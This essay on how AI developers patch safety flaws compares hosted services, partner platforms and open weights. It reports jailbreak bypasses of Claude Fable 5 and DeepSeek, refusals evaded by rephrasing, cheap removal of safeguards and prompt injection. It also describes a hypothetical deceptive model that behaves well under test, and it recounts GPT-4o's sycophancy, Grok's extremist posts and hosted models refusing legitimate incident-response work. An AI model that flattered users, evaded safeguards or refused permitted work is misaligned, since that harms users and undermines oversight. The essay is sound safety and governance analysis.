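# Patching safety flaws in deployed AI models: hosted services, partner platforms and open weights

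## What it means to patch a model, and the three routes a fix can take

AI developers keep finding faults in their models after release, and some of these faults affect safety. A model may explain how to break into a computer network if a user phrases the request cleverly enough, or it may encourage a distressed person's delusions. A patch is any change made after release that removes or blocks such a fault. The term comes from ordinary software, where a phone maker sends out a corrected version and each phone installs it. A patch for an AI model often changes something around the model rather than the model itself. The model may also be running on the developer's own servers, on another company's, or on a laptop the developer doesn't know about.

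How quickly a fix protects people depends largely on where the model runs, which is one reason people disagree about how developers should distribute their models. Some want the most capable models kept on servers the developer controls. Others want published models that no company can alter or switch off remotely. A third group accepts publication but wants the safety work finished first.

### Four places to put a fix

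A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. A chatbot adds three more layers. The developer's software places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Access rules control which accounts may use which model. In *Silent Updates*, a study of how AI companies disclose changes to released models, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that many changes happen outside the weights, although governance frameworks focus mostly on the weights.

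Changing the weights means training the model further and then checking that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Staff train the model on examples of good answers, then score its own answers and adjust the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. The updated model then goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates this way in roughly a year. Researchers have also looked for quicker methods. *Patcher* (2026) uses the term "model patching" for a narrow adjustment of the weights that corrects one failure without full retraining. However, a user's report may describe only a symptom of a wider problem. If an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in the model, correcting the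 response to the reported prompt can leave the trigger working in other prompts.

The system prompt is only text, so a developer can rewrite it in an evening. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model had flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, by the software developer Simon Willison, gives the wording before and after the change. The old version included the line "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI said only that the new prompt reduced much of the harm, and it later restored the earlier weights. A prompt can also supply facts that training could not. Willison (2026) reproduced a notice that informs Anthropic's model Claude of events after its training data ends.

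A new classifier takes longer than a new prompt because someone has to train it and find out what it blocks by mistake. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June, into identifying software vulnerabilities and in one case writing code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, ready by the end of the month, blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The classifier catches the request but doesn't remove Fable 5's ability to find the vulnerabilities, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains. Updating a machine-learning detector can change what it flags in unexpected ways, so the method in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying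 Protection* (2025) never alters a detector already in service. Engineers install the new version beside the old one, move customers across gradually, and can switch back at once.

Access rules are the least precise layer to change and usually the fastest. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options, from blocking one user to shutting a model down. Anthropic came close to the far end of that range on 12 June 2026, when it suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for everyone. The US government had imposed export controls on both models, and the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Smaller changes are routine. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers capabilities it withholds from ordinary accounts. Since September 2026, individual members of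 that programme return to standard access unless they sign in with a physical security key (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*).

Developers often respond to a single incident at several layers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how accounts linked to Chinese security bodies used Claude to monitor dissidents. In one case, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user rephrased it. Anthropic banned the accounts, began tracking the users' digital signatures, and said it was using the findings in new safeguards and in training its models.

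### Who has to act

On a hosted service, which people reach through the developer's own app or programming interface (API), the developer can apply a new filter or new weights alone, and the change can take effect from a user's next request. The main exception is the pinned version, a dated copy that a business keeps using because its product depends on steady behaviour. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five document how to keep using a fixed copy. Other names are aliases, which the developer can point to a different model. DeepSeek, for example, kept "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A customer using an alias receives corrected weights automatically, while one using a pinned version must switch or wait for the developer to retire it. A ban or a new filter can cover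 both customers because it doesn't depend on which weights are running.

In the partner channel, users reach the model through another company, which may be a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, or the maker of an app built on the model. The developer has to release the fix and the partner has to deploy it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products on 1 July, but said only that it would return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". An app maker may add to the delay by pinning its app to one version of the model. It may also have written its own system prompt, in which case a correction to the developer's chatbot prompt doesn't affect the app.

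Anyone may download open weights, so everyone who holds a copy has to install a fix themselves. The developer can publish a corrected file, but each holder must hear about it, download it, and repeat any customising they had done to the old one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that hosts can roll out a fix to everyone, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Releasing the weights also weakens most other safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them universally once the weights are public.

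*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) addresses the problem that major releases are infrequent and costly to deploy, which leaves people on models with known safety gaps. It proposes a compact update that customers apply to their own copy. This is less work, but someone still has to apply the update, and not everyone will hear that they need to. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one flawed model into 449 code repositories, 82 hosted demonstration apps and 24 further models derived from it, while the warnings stayed attached to the original. That flaw was a conventional security hole, an unsafe file that was dangerous to load, but a model with a behavioural flaw would spread by the same paths.

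### Measuring the delay

Protecting users from a flaw can take up to six stages. Someone discovers the flaw, someone reports it to the developer, and the developer builds a fix and then releases it. On the partner channel, the partner also has to release it, and finally the user's copy or app is updated. The sycophancy episode went through most of these stages in four days. OpenAI finished rolling out the bad update on Friday 25 April 2025 and spent two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI released a new system prompt that night and began returning to the old weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Discovery took roughly half of the four days. Building the fix took little time because the earlier model was still available, and ChatGPT's users had nothing to install.

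The route matters chiefly for the last three stages, and a simple measure captures them. Let F(t) be the share of use that the fix covers t days after it is ready. Then 1 − F(t) is the share still exposed on that day, and total exposure up to day T is the sum:

$$E(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)$$

One unit of E(T) is a day on which nobody has protection. If the fix never reaches a share u of use, then 1 − F(t) never drops below u, so E(T) is at least uT however fast everyone else updates.

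In an invented example, 70% of a model's use is on the developer's own service, 20% goes through a cloud partner and 10% runs on downloaded copies. The developer protects its own service immediately, but the partner's customers stay exposed for 10 days. Half of the use on downloaded copies stays exposed for 30 days until those copies are updated. The other half is never updated, so u is 5%.

| Days after the fix is ready | Covered, F(t) | Exposed, 1 − F(t) | Added to E |
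|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 70% | 30% | 3.0 |
| 11 to 30 | 90% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 31 to 100 | 95% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Total | | | 8.5 |

If the partner halved its delay, the total would fall by one day, to 7.5. Over a full year, the original total grows to 21.75 days, and 18.25 of those come from the 5% who never update. Speed matters most in the first weeks, but after that the total depends mainly on how many update at all.

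The sum excludes the time spent building the fix. If that takes 14 days, it adds 14 days of full exposure on every route, unless the developer suspends the model in the meantime. The sum also counts users as safe once the fix reaches them, whether or not it works.

Real figures for 1 − F(t) are easy to misread. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) plots such a curve for ordinary software components inside language-model projects. The median update came 11 days after a corrected version appeared, and the curve flattened at around 100 days. The study used only updates that projects made, so a project that never updated would not appear. The curve therefore shows how long updates took but gives almost no information about u.

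### Whether the user wants the fix

The arithmetic so far treats all exposed use alike, which is about right for some flaws. A chatbot that feeds a delusion hurts the person using it, and so does an AI assistant that follows instructions hidden in a web page, for example by forwarding the user's private email to a stranger. Security researchers call the second case prompt injection, and Willison (2024) objected to people confusing it with jailbreaking. According to Willison's definitions, as recorded in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection exploits an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model. In the usual jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the victim is somebody else.

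For patching, the distinction that matters is whether the person in charge of the copy would accept the fix. This differs slightly from the distinction Bengio and colleagues draw between malicious use and malfunctions. The hidden instructions in a prompt injection are malicious, but they target the user, who would surely accept a fix. Flattery is a less clear case, since OpenAI's trial users appeared to like the sycophantic model, and some people may prefer that version even though it is bad for them. Even so, they have no strong reason to look for an unpatched copy.

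Someone who wants help with a cyberattack does have a reason to seek out an unpatched copy, so average adoption of the patch hardly matters in this case. A determined attacker will use whichever available copy gives the most help once its safeguards have been bypassed. Patching a copy reduces that help only if it was the most useful one available, and then only to the level of the next best. In the invented example, 5% of use never updates, which leaves 5% of users at risk if the flaw is flattery. If the flaw is a jailbreak and an unpatched file is still available for download, anyone who wants the file can get it as easily on day 365 as on day 1.

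Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it proposes to rate jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", which is low if existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer the same help. It judged the Fable 5 bypass minor by this test because every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in that finding because it wanted its model back on the market, but the test is the right one.

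AISI's measurements give a rough idea of how much less capable the next best copy is. In mid-2026 the strongest open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got round this with a few repeated attempts. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's, so price would not deter an attacker either. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

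People who misuse AI combine and replace models. According to the news report *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, OpenAI's investigators found many of them using ChatGPT alongside other companies' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant, apparently working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it.

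Bengio and colleagues expect that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open model, and they regard removing a model from the big download sites as a significant barrier to casual offenders. A patch on the popular services reduces harm from these users roughly in proportion to its coverage, even while a less safe copy exists elsewhere.

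## The case for keeping models on servers the developer controls

People who want AI companies to keep their most capable models on their own servers expect safeguards to fail, because no developer can test every use of a general-purpose model before release. Some flaws will appear only once the public has the model. They then need to be corrected for all users at once, which only a developer that has kept the weights to itself can do. OpenAI (2020) made this argument when it launched its first commercial API, for the language model GPT-3. The company wrote that releasing the model this way felt "inherently safer" than publishing a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

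After about two years of running the API, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government inquiry that hosting had allowed it, working with Microsoft, to find state-backed hacking groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupt their operations. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

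### Using a model without holding a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general theory. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool they can use. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's design or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or making their own version. A developer who publishes the weights gives up the second set, and each holder of the file can then choose whether to keep the use controls.

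Shevlane argues that developers cannot block only the bad uses of a system by withholding part of it, because any technical information that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. One example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users therefore could not get the chatbot to reply, while others found substitute code online and had the whole system.

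Nobody can recall published weights, which matters because a model's effects depend on things that change after release, including what other tools exist and how many people want to misuse it. On a hosted service, the developer can update protections over time and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe.

Shevlane considered whether a model running on users' own machines could keep its protections. Researchers had proposed encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or making the model so sensitive to weight changes that retraining would ruin it. He judged this an "uphill struggle", partly because the developer cannot monitor how people use a local copy. He also expected hosting to provide some of the benefits of openness. For instance, an outside researcher could send the developer a program for studying the model's internal workings, and the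 developer could run it and return the results.

### Five kinds of correction

Shevlane treated the power to revoke access as one advantage among several, and a year later O'Brien and colleagues made it their whole subject. They give several reasons why testing before release will miss dangers. A test cannot reproduce every interaction with other software and organisations, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. People also find ways to make an existing model more capable, for example by connecting it to other programs, so even a perfectly tested model could be dangerous a year later.

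They sort the possible responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five kinds:

- **Restricting users.** The developer blocks people who have misused the model. It can also do the reverse and cut off everyone except an approved list.
- **Limiting frequency of access.** The developer caps the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications.
- **Restricting capabilities.** The developer filters outputs, shortens the text a model can handle at once, stops customers from retraining it, or tries to train a dangerous skill out of it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.
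- **Restricting uses.** The developer bans high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model, or cuts off its access to the web and other tools.
- **Shutting the model down.** The developer withdraws it from the market, powers off the servers, or deletes it.

These kinds of restriction work together, as in one of the paper's invented scenarios. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and customers start building automated agents that the old limit had made impractical. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It spends several months identifying the culprits and adding narrower restrictions before it raises the limit again. It never has to retrain the model, so its first response can be quick.

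Developers also need people ready to respond quickly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a standing team modelled on a security operations centre, which monitors a large organisation's computer systems around the clock. The team would have a written plan, agreed thresholds for acting and clear authority to do so. In another of their scenarios, a model begins hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. An automatic limit disconnects most users. By five o'clock the team has worked out that this is some kind of hack, and its leader orders a full shutdown while the chief executive is still asleep. Customers whose work affects safety would already have a fallback, such as an older model or human operators.

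Companies have since built parts of this. In 2025, Anthropic listed "rapid response" among its protections against weapons-related misuse, along with monitoring and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) write in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that the engineering side of this work has been studied less than the organisational side. They want methods for shutting a model down without disabling the services that rely on it. They also point out that changing or withdrawing a model makes it harder for scientists to repeat earlier experiments.

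### What a developer gives up by publishing

All five kinds require the developer to control access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models for this reason, writing in their abstract that the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer would also lose control if someone stole the weights or if a future model copied itself to other machines. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the weights and guard them well.

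O'Brien and colleagues see one remaining option after a model is published. Most large-scale AI services run on rented servers, so a cloud company might be able to trace a published model to a customer and switch it off. That would not help with a model small enough to run at home.

OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger, gpt-oss-120b, needs a single high-end processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concedes that once the models are released, determined attackers could retrain them to bypass refusals or to cause harm directly, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". This admission is more persuasive because OpenAI was launching the models and had an incentive to play the problem down.

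OpenAI could not correct the models after release, so it tried to find out beforehand how much damage they could do. To simulate a skilled, well-funded attacker, it retrained gpt-oss-120b to comply with dangerous requests and to perform better at biology and hacking. The retrained model still did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability in either field. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already performed nearly as well. OpenAI could therefore give up the ability to revoke the models because it expected little need for it. The same reasoning would not justify publishing a model that reached the "High" level.

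According to the model card, businesses that run the gpt-oss models may also have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around OpenAI's hosted products. One of the simplest safeguards, the system prompt, is less reliable in these models. OpenAI tested whether models would withhold a phrase that the system prompt had forbidden when a user tried to extract it. The larger gpt-oss model scored 78%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a hosted model that resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. A business that tries to block a new jailbreak by rewriting the system prompt may therefore have less success than OpenAI would. A business with the skill and time can retrain its copy instead.

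### Would a company withdraw its own product?

A developer that can correct a model may still prefer not to. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing a model breaks customers' products, may violate contracts, and sends business to competitors who might be less careful. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw their models as those models become part of other people's products.

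Supporters of developer-controlled hosting reply that developers and governments can prepare before an emergency to make acting less costly. Contracts can allow corrections and exclude the resulting downtime from uptime guarantees. Customers can receive refunds and an older model to fall back on. Companies could also share the losses from a withdrawal through mutual insurance, as shipowners do with their losses, and regulators could penalise a firm that leaves a dangerous model running. Having five kinds of correction also helps, because a company that would resist a shutdown might accept a filter or a lower usage limit.

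Somebody would have to set up most of this, and the authors expect the problems to take significant work to solve. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is weak evidence that companies will act unprompted, since it followed a government order. Companies also profit from the arrangement they are defending. When OpenAI explained in 2020 why it had chosen an API, its first reason was that sales would help pay for its research.

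Still, the objection is weaker than it first appears. Shevlane suggested that regulators or an independent body could make decisions about access, instead of the companies selling the models. A court or regulator can also order a reluctant developer to correct a hosted model, which the developer would be unable to do if the weights were public.

### Questions for the evidence

Being able to correct a model protects people only if several other conditions are met. The case for hosting depends on those conditions, so it needs evidence of how often they are met.

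Hosting a model helps the developer notice flaws because the developer can examine how people use it. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers outside the live conversation to look for jailbreaks, and also invites security researchers to report ones they find in Fable 5. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that patient attackers can spread out their activity so that no single event raises an alarm. If the developer makes its alarms more sensitive, staff may get so many false ones that they stop taking them seriously.

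A fix can come too late, because automated systems can do great damage in very little time. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Some harm also can't be reversed. If a user has already obtained and circulated the design of a dangerous pathogen, closing the account can prevent a second case but won't take the design out of circulation.

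In one of the paper's scenarios, attackers find new ways past a model's filters faster than the company can block them, so it has to withdraw the model. If this were typical, developers would often have to choose between leaving a flaw open and shutting down a product.

Some partners hold their own copy of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that oblige these partners to carry out the developer's corrections, so the developer's control over those copies depends on the contract and the partner's compliance with it.

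A correction has to pass all four tests, so it can often fail even if each test's failure rate is modest. For illustration, if corrections passed each test 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 41% (0.8⁴) would pass all four.

Whether an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available matters mainly for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can switch to it. O'Brien and colleagues recognised in 2023 that open models might soon match a model that a company had restricted, and OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that frontier capabilities "will eventually proliferate widely". By October 2026, the eight highest-ranked models on one leading index were all closed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If open models stay only a few months behind, correcting a hosted model can keep a new capability from determined attackers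 for about that long, which is useful mainly if defenders use the time to prepare.

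## The case for open weights that no one can change or switch off

A developer that can correct every copy of a hosted model overnight can damage them all just as quickly, by mistake or on purpose. Supporters of open weights base much of their case on this risk. They accept that nobody can recall published weights but see this as an advantage, because a hospital with its own copy still has a working model whatever happens to the company that trained it.

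This view gained many corporate backers in the summer of 2026. In an open letter dated 24 July, companies and other organisations urged US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The 25 original signatories listed in Nvidia's copy included Meta, Mistral, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, including Amazon. Google and OpenAI also joined, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. Both companies would profit if more people ran open models, since Nvidia sells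 the chips and Microsoft rents out the servers.

### What open weights protect against

Anyone who has a model's weights can test it for as long as they like and publish the results without the developer's consent. Outsiders see much less of a closed model, which the signatories warn can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Someone who finds a fault in an open model can retrain their copy and share the corrected version, even if the developer has lost interest or gone out of business.

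Holding a copy also lets users decide when to update. A bank can run a new version beside the old one for a month, compare the two on its own customers' questions, and reject the new one if it does worse. Organisations will update at different times, so the first to install a faulty update can warn the rest.

The signatories also worry that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, had raised a similar concern after the US government's order against Claude Fable 5. He wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that businesses and countries were hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". A company that can restrict its model for safety reasons can also restrict it for commercial ones, and Ng objected to Anthropic's own decision to restrict developers from using Fable 5 to build competing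 language models.

Ng returned to the subject in July in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), where he compares a language model to a hammer, which can help or harm depending mostly on who uses it. He still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but he believes openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is dangerous that open weights can't be recalled. The letter's signatories concede the risk and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Amodei doubts that this works in every field. In a reply for Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could soon help someone turn a pandemic-level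 virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even at the pace of the US crash programme for Covid vaccines. Vaccinating a population takes longer than repairing a vulnerable server, which a company can often do within days. The signatories' example of attackers and defenders comes from cybersecurity, where their argument is strongest. Amodei says Anthropic has never sought a ban on open weights.

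### How far the comparison with Linux holds

Much of the confidence in open models comes from the history of open-source software, especially Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Volunteers and companies improved Linux together until it displaced many closed rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that open models would follow the same path and be safer than closed ones.

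Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept part of the comparison with open-source software. Programmers say that "many eyes make all bugs shallow", and many people can probe an open model for biased or dangerous answers. The developer of a closed model has fewer testers and often keeps their findings private.

The comparison is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the code that causes it, write a correction and offer it to the project's maintainers. If they accept it, everyone gets it in the next version. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code this way so that Linux works well on their chips. A model's weights are billions of numbers, with no readable line to correct. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't confidently predict what a change to the weights will do without studying and experimenting with the training data, which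 Meta did not publish for its Llama models. Their example is a model that overuses the word "delve". This may come from Nigerian English in its training data, but outsiders can't check without access to that data.

Open-source programmers can also fork a project, copying all of it and developing it in a new direction. Apple built the core of macOS on open code from the Berkeley Software Distribution and the GNU Project. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 in the same way. Training loses information as it compresses the data into weights, and outsiders can't recover it from the weights, just as they couldn't work out a cake's exact recipe by eating it. They can still adjust a model by training it further, but they can't rebuild it.

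Linux benefits from having many people inspect its code partly because one person's correction goes into a version that others install. But a hospital that retrains its copy of an open model to stop it giving dangerous dosage advice has repaired only that copy. The original developer has no simple way to merge the repair into the next release, and may never hear about it. Nobel and colleagues conclude that users who discover a deep flaw may have to ask the original developer for help, as they would with a closed model. They also note that a determined person can remove an open model's safeguards for less than $200.

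The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more favourable to open models. CISA's *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source* draws on a long debate about publishing hacking tools that both defenders and criminals can use. Most security professionals came to think that publishing these tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, who often get them anyway.

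CISA expects malicious users to get round many of a model's protections, so it puts more emphasis on outside defences, such as software built to resist common attacks. Openness can help more with harms that the person running the model wants to avoid. However, CISA agrees with Nobel and colleagues about the missing training data. If a developer publishes the weights without that data, users have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate" flaws, so CISA holds the developer responsible for making the model safe. This objection is much weaker for a model whose developer also publishes the training data and code.

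### When a faulty update reaches everyone at once

The best-documented example of a central update causing damage comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file of new detection rules, which crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but machines that had already crashed could not simply download the correction. Administrators generally had to repair each one by hand, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

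Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. Airlines stopped flights, and hospitals and government agencies lost systems. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

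The crash happened because a template for the detection rules specified 21 pieces of information, but the program on the customer's computer supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the months-long delay in noticing this to the 21st entry, which was a wildcard that matched anything in the company's tests and in the first rules it released, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value for that entry, and the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the rule because it was also written for 21 items.

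Poor testing caused the crash, but central control made it so widespread. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main Falcon program, and cautious ones did, but CrowdStrike sent the detection rules through a separate channel regardless of this choice. It has since let customers decide when and where to install the rules. Similarly, running an open model on one's own machine gives little protection if the supplier can still change it remotely.

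A staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage. In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Crashes are easy to notice, so the first group would have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike reached the same conclusion and now releases these files in stages.

It had a reason for sending them all at once, which was to protect customers against new attacks quickly. The same trade-off applies to a patch for an AI model. F(t), the share of use that a fix has reached after t days, is also the share that a faulty fix can harm. Suppose a developer gives an update to 1% of users on day 1, 10% on day 2 and everyone from day 3, and that it would catch and withdraw a faulty update by the end of day 1. If the update is faulty, staging reduces the harm from one day for everyone to the equivalent of 0.01 days,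 a saving of 0.99. If the update is sound, staging leaves people exposed to the old flaw for the equivalent of 0.99 + 0.90 = 1.89 days. Let p be the chance that an update is faulty, and let a day with the faulty update be k times as bad as a day with the old flaw. Staging is worthwhile if

$$0.99\,k\,p > 1.89\,(1-p)$$

If a faulty update is as bad as the old flaw, staging is worthwhile only if at least about two-thirds of updates are faulty. If a faulty update is 100 times worse, a failure rate of 2% is enough. Staging clearly makes sense for an update that can crash a hospital's computers, but probably not for a filter that might block a few harmless questions and closes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

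### GPT-4o and the limits of a trial

OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small group, but the results were misleading because those users seemed to like the new model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry. Its reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

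OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but managers launched it anyway because users had responded well.

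This was a failure of testing and judgement. Adding more stages would have helped only if OpenAI had changed what it measured, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up data that had helped cause the problem. A slower rollout might still have reduced the number of people affected, since complaints from the wider public contributed to the decision to withdraw the model. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy test and said it would let doubts from expert testers block a launch.

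OpenAI's central control of ChatGPT exposed more people to GPT-4o's flattery, although it also made the quick rollback possible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. If GPT-4o had been an open model, cautious users could have kept the earlier version and avoided the flattery. But some of those who installed the new version would probably have kept using it after OpenAI withdrew it.

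### Grok and deliberate changes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its Grok chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 this bot praised Hitler, insulted people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025) blames a software change made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the previous night, which accidentally added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. One told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The bot therefore echoed extremists who wrote to it. Staff noticed the next morning and searched for the guilty lines by removing instructions and observing the effect. They switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change.

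If that is the whole explanation, xAI had a testing problem that a staged release would have reduced. The company says it normally tests the bot's prompt against many kinds of user, but the accidental instructions evidently escaped those tests. If the change had reached only 1% of replies overnight, staff could have found it in the morning with far fewer posts affected, though even a handful of replies from a public bot can cause a scandal.

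NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to a different change, which xAI made openly the weekend before. xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could support them, and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Musk had complained about Grok's answers on political violence and promised to change them. xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness on the Tuesday of the outburst. Both accounts could be true, since both changes pushed the bot in the same direction.

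A staged rollout doesn't prevent a deliberate change, because the people who could halt the rollout want it to continue. The harm here comes from central control itself, since whoever runs a popular chatbot can alter what it tells millions of people about politics. In May 2025, xAI's Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which the company attributed to an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt. xAI then made the prompt public, which lets outsiders notice such a change but not refuse it.

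Open weights would have given only limited protection. According to xAI, the fault was outside the model, and no other service that used Grok's models was affected. X could have attached the same instructions to an open model, and its users would have seen similar posts. Anyone running their own copy would have been unaffected, but the people reading X were using the company's bot.

### Refusals in an emergency

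In July 2026, safeguards on hosted models hindered a company responding to a cyberattack. Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some internal data. The company wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", the company wrote. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

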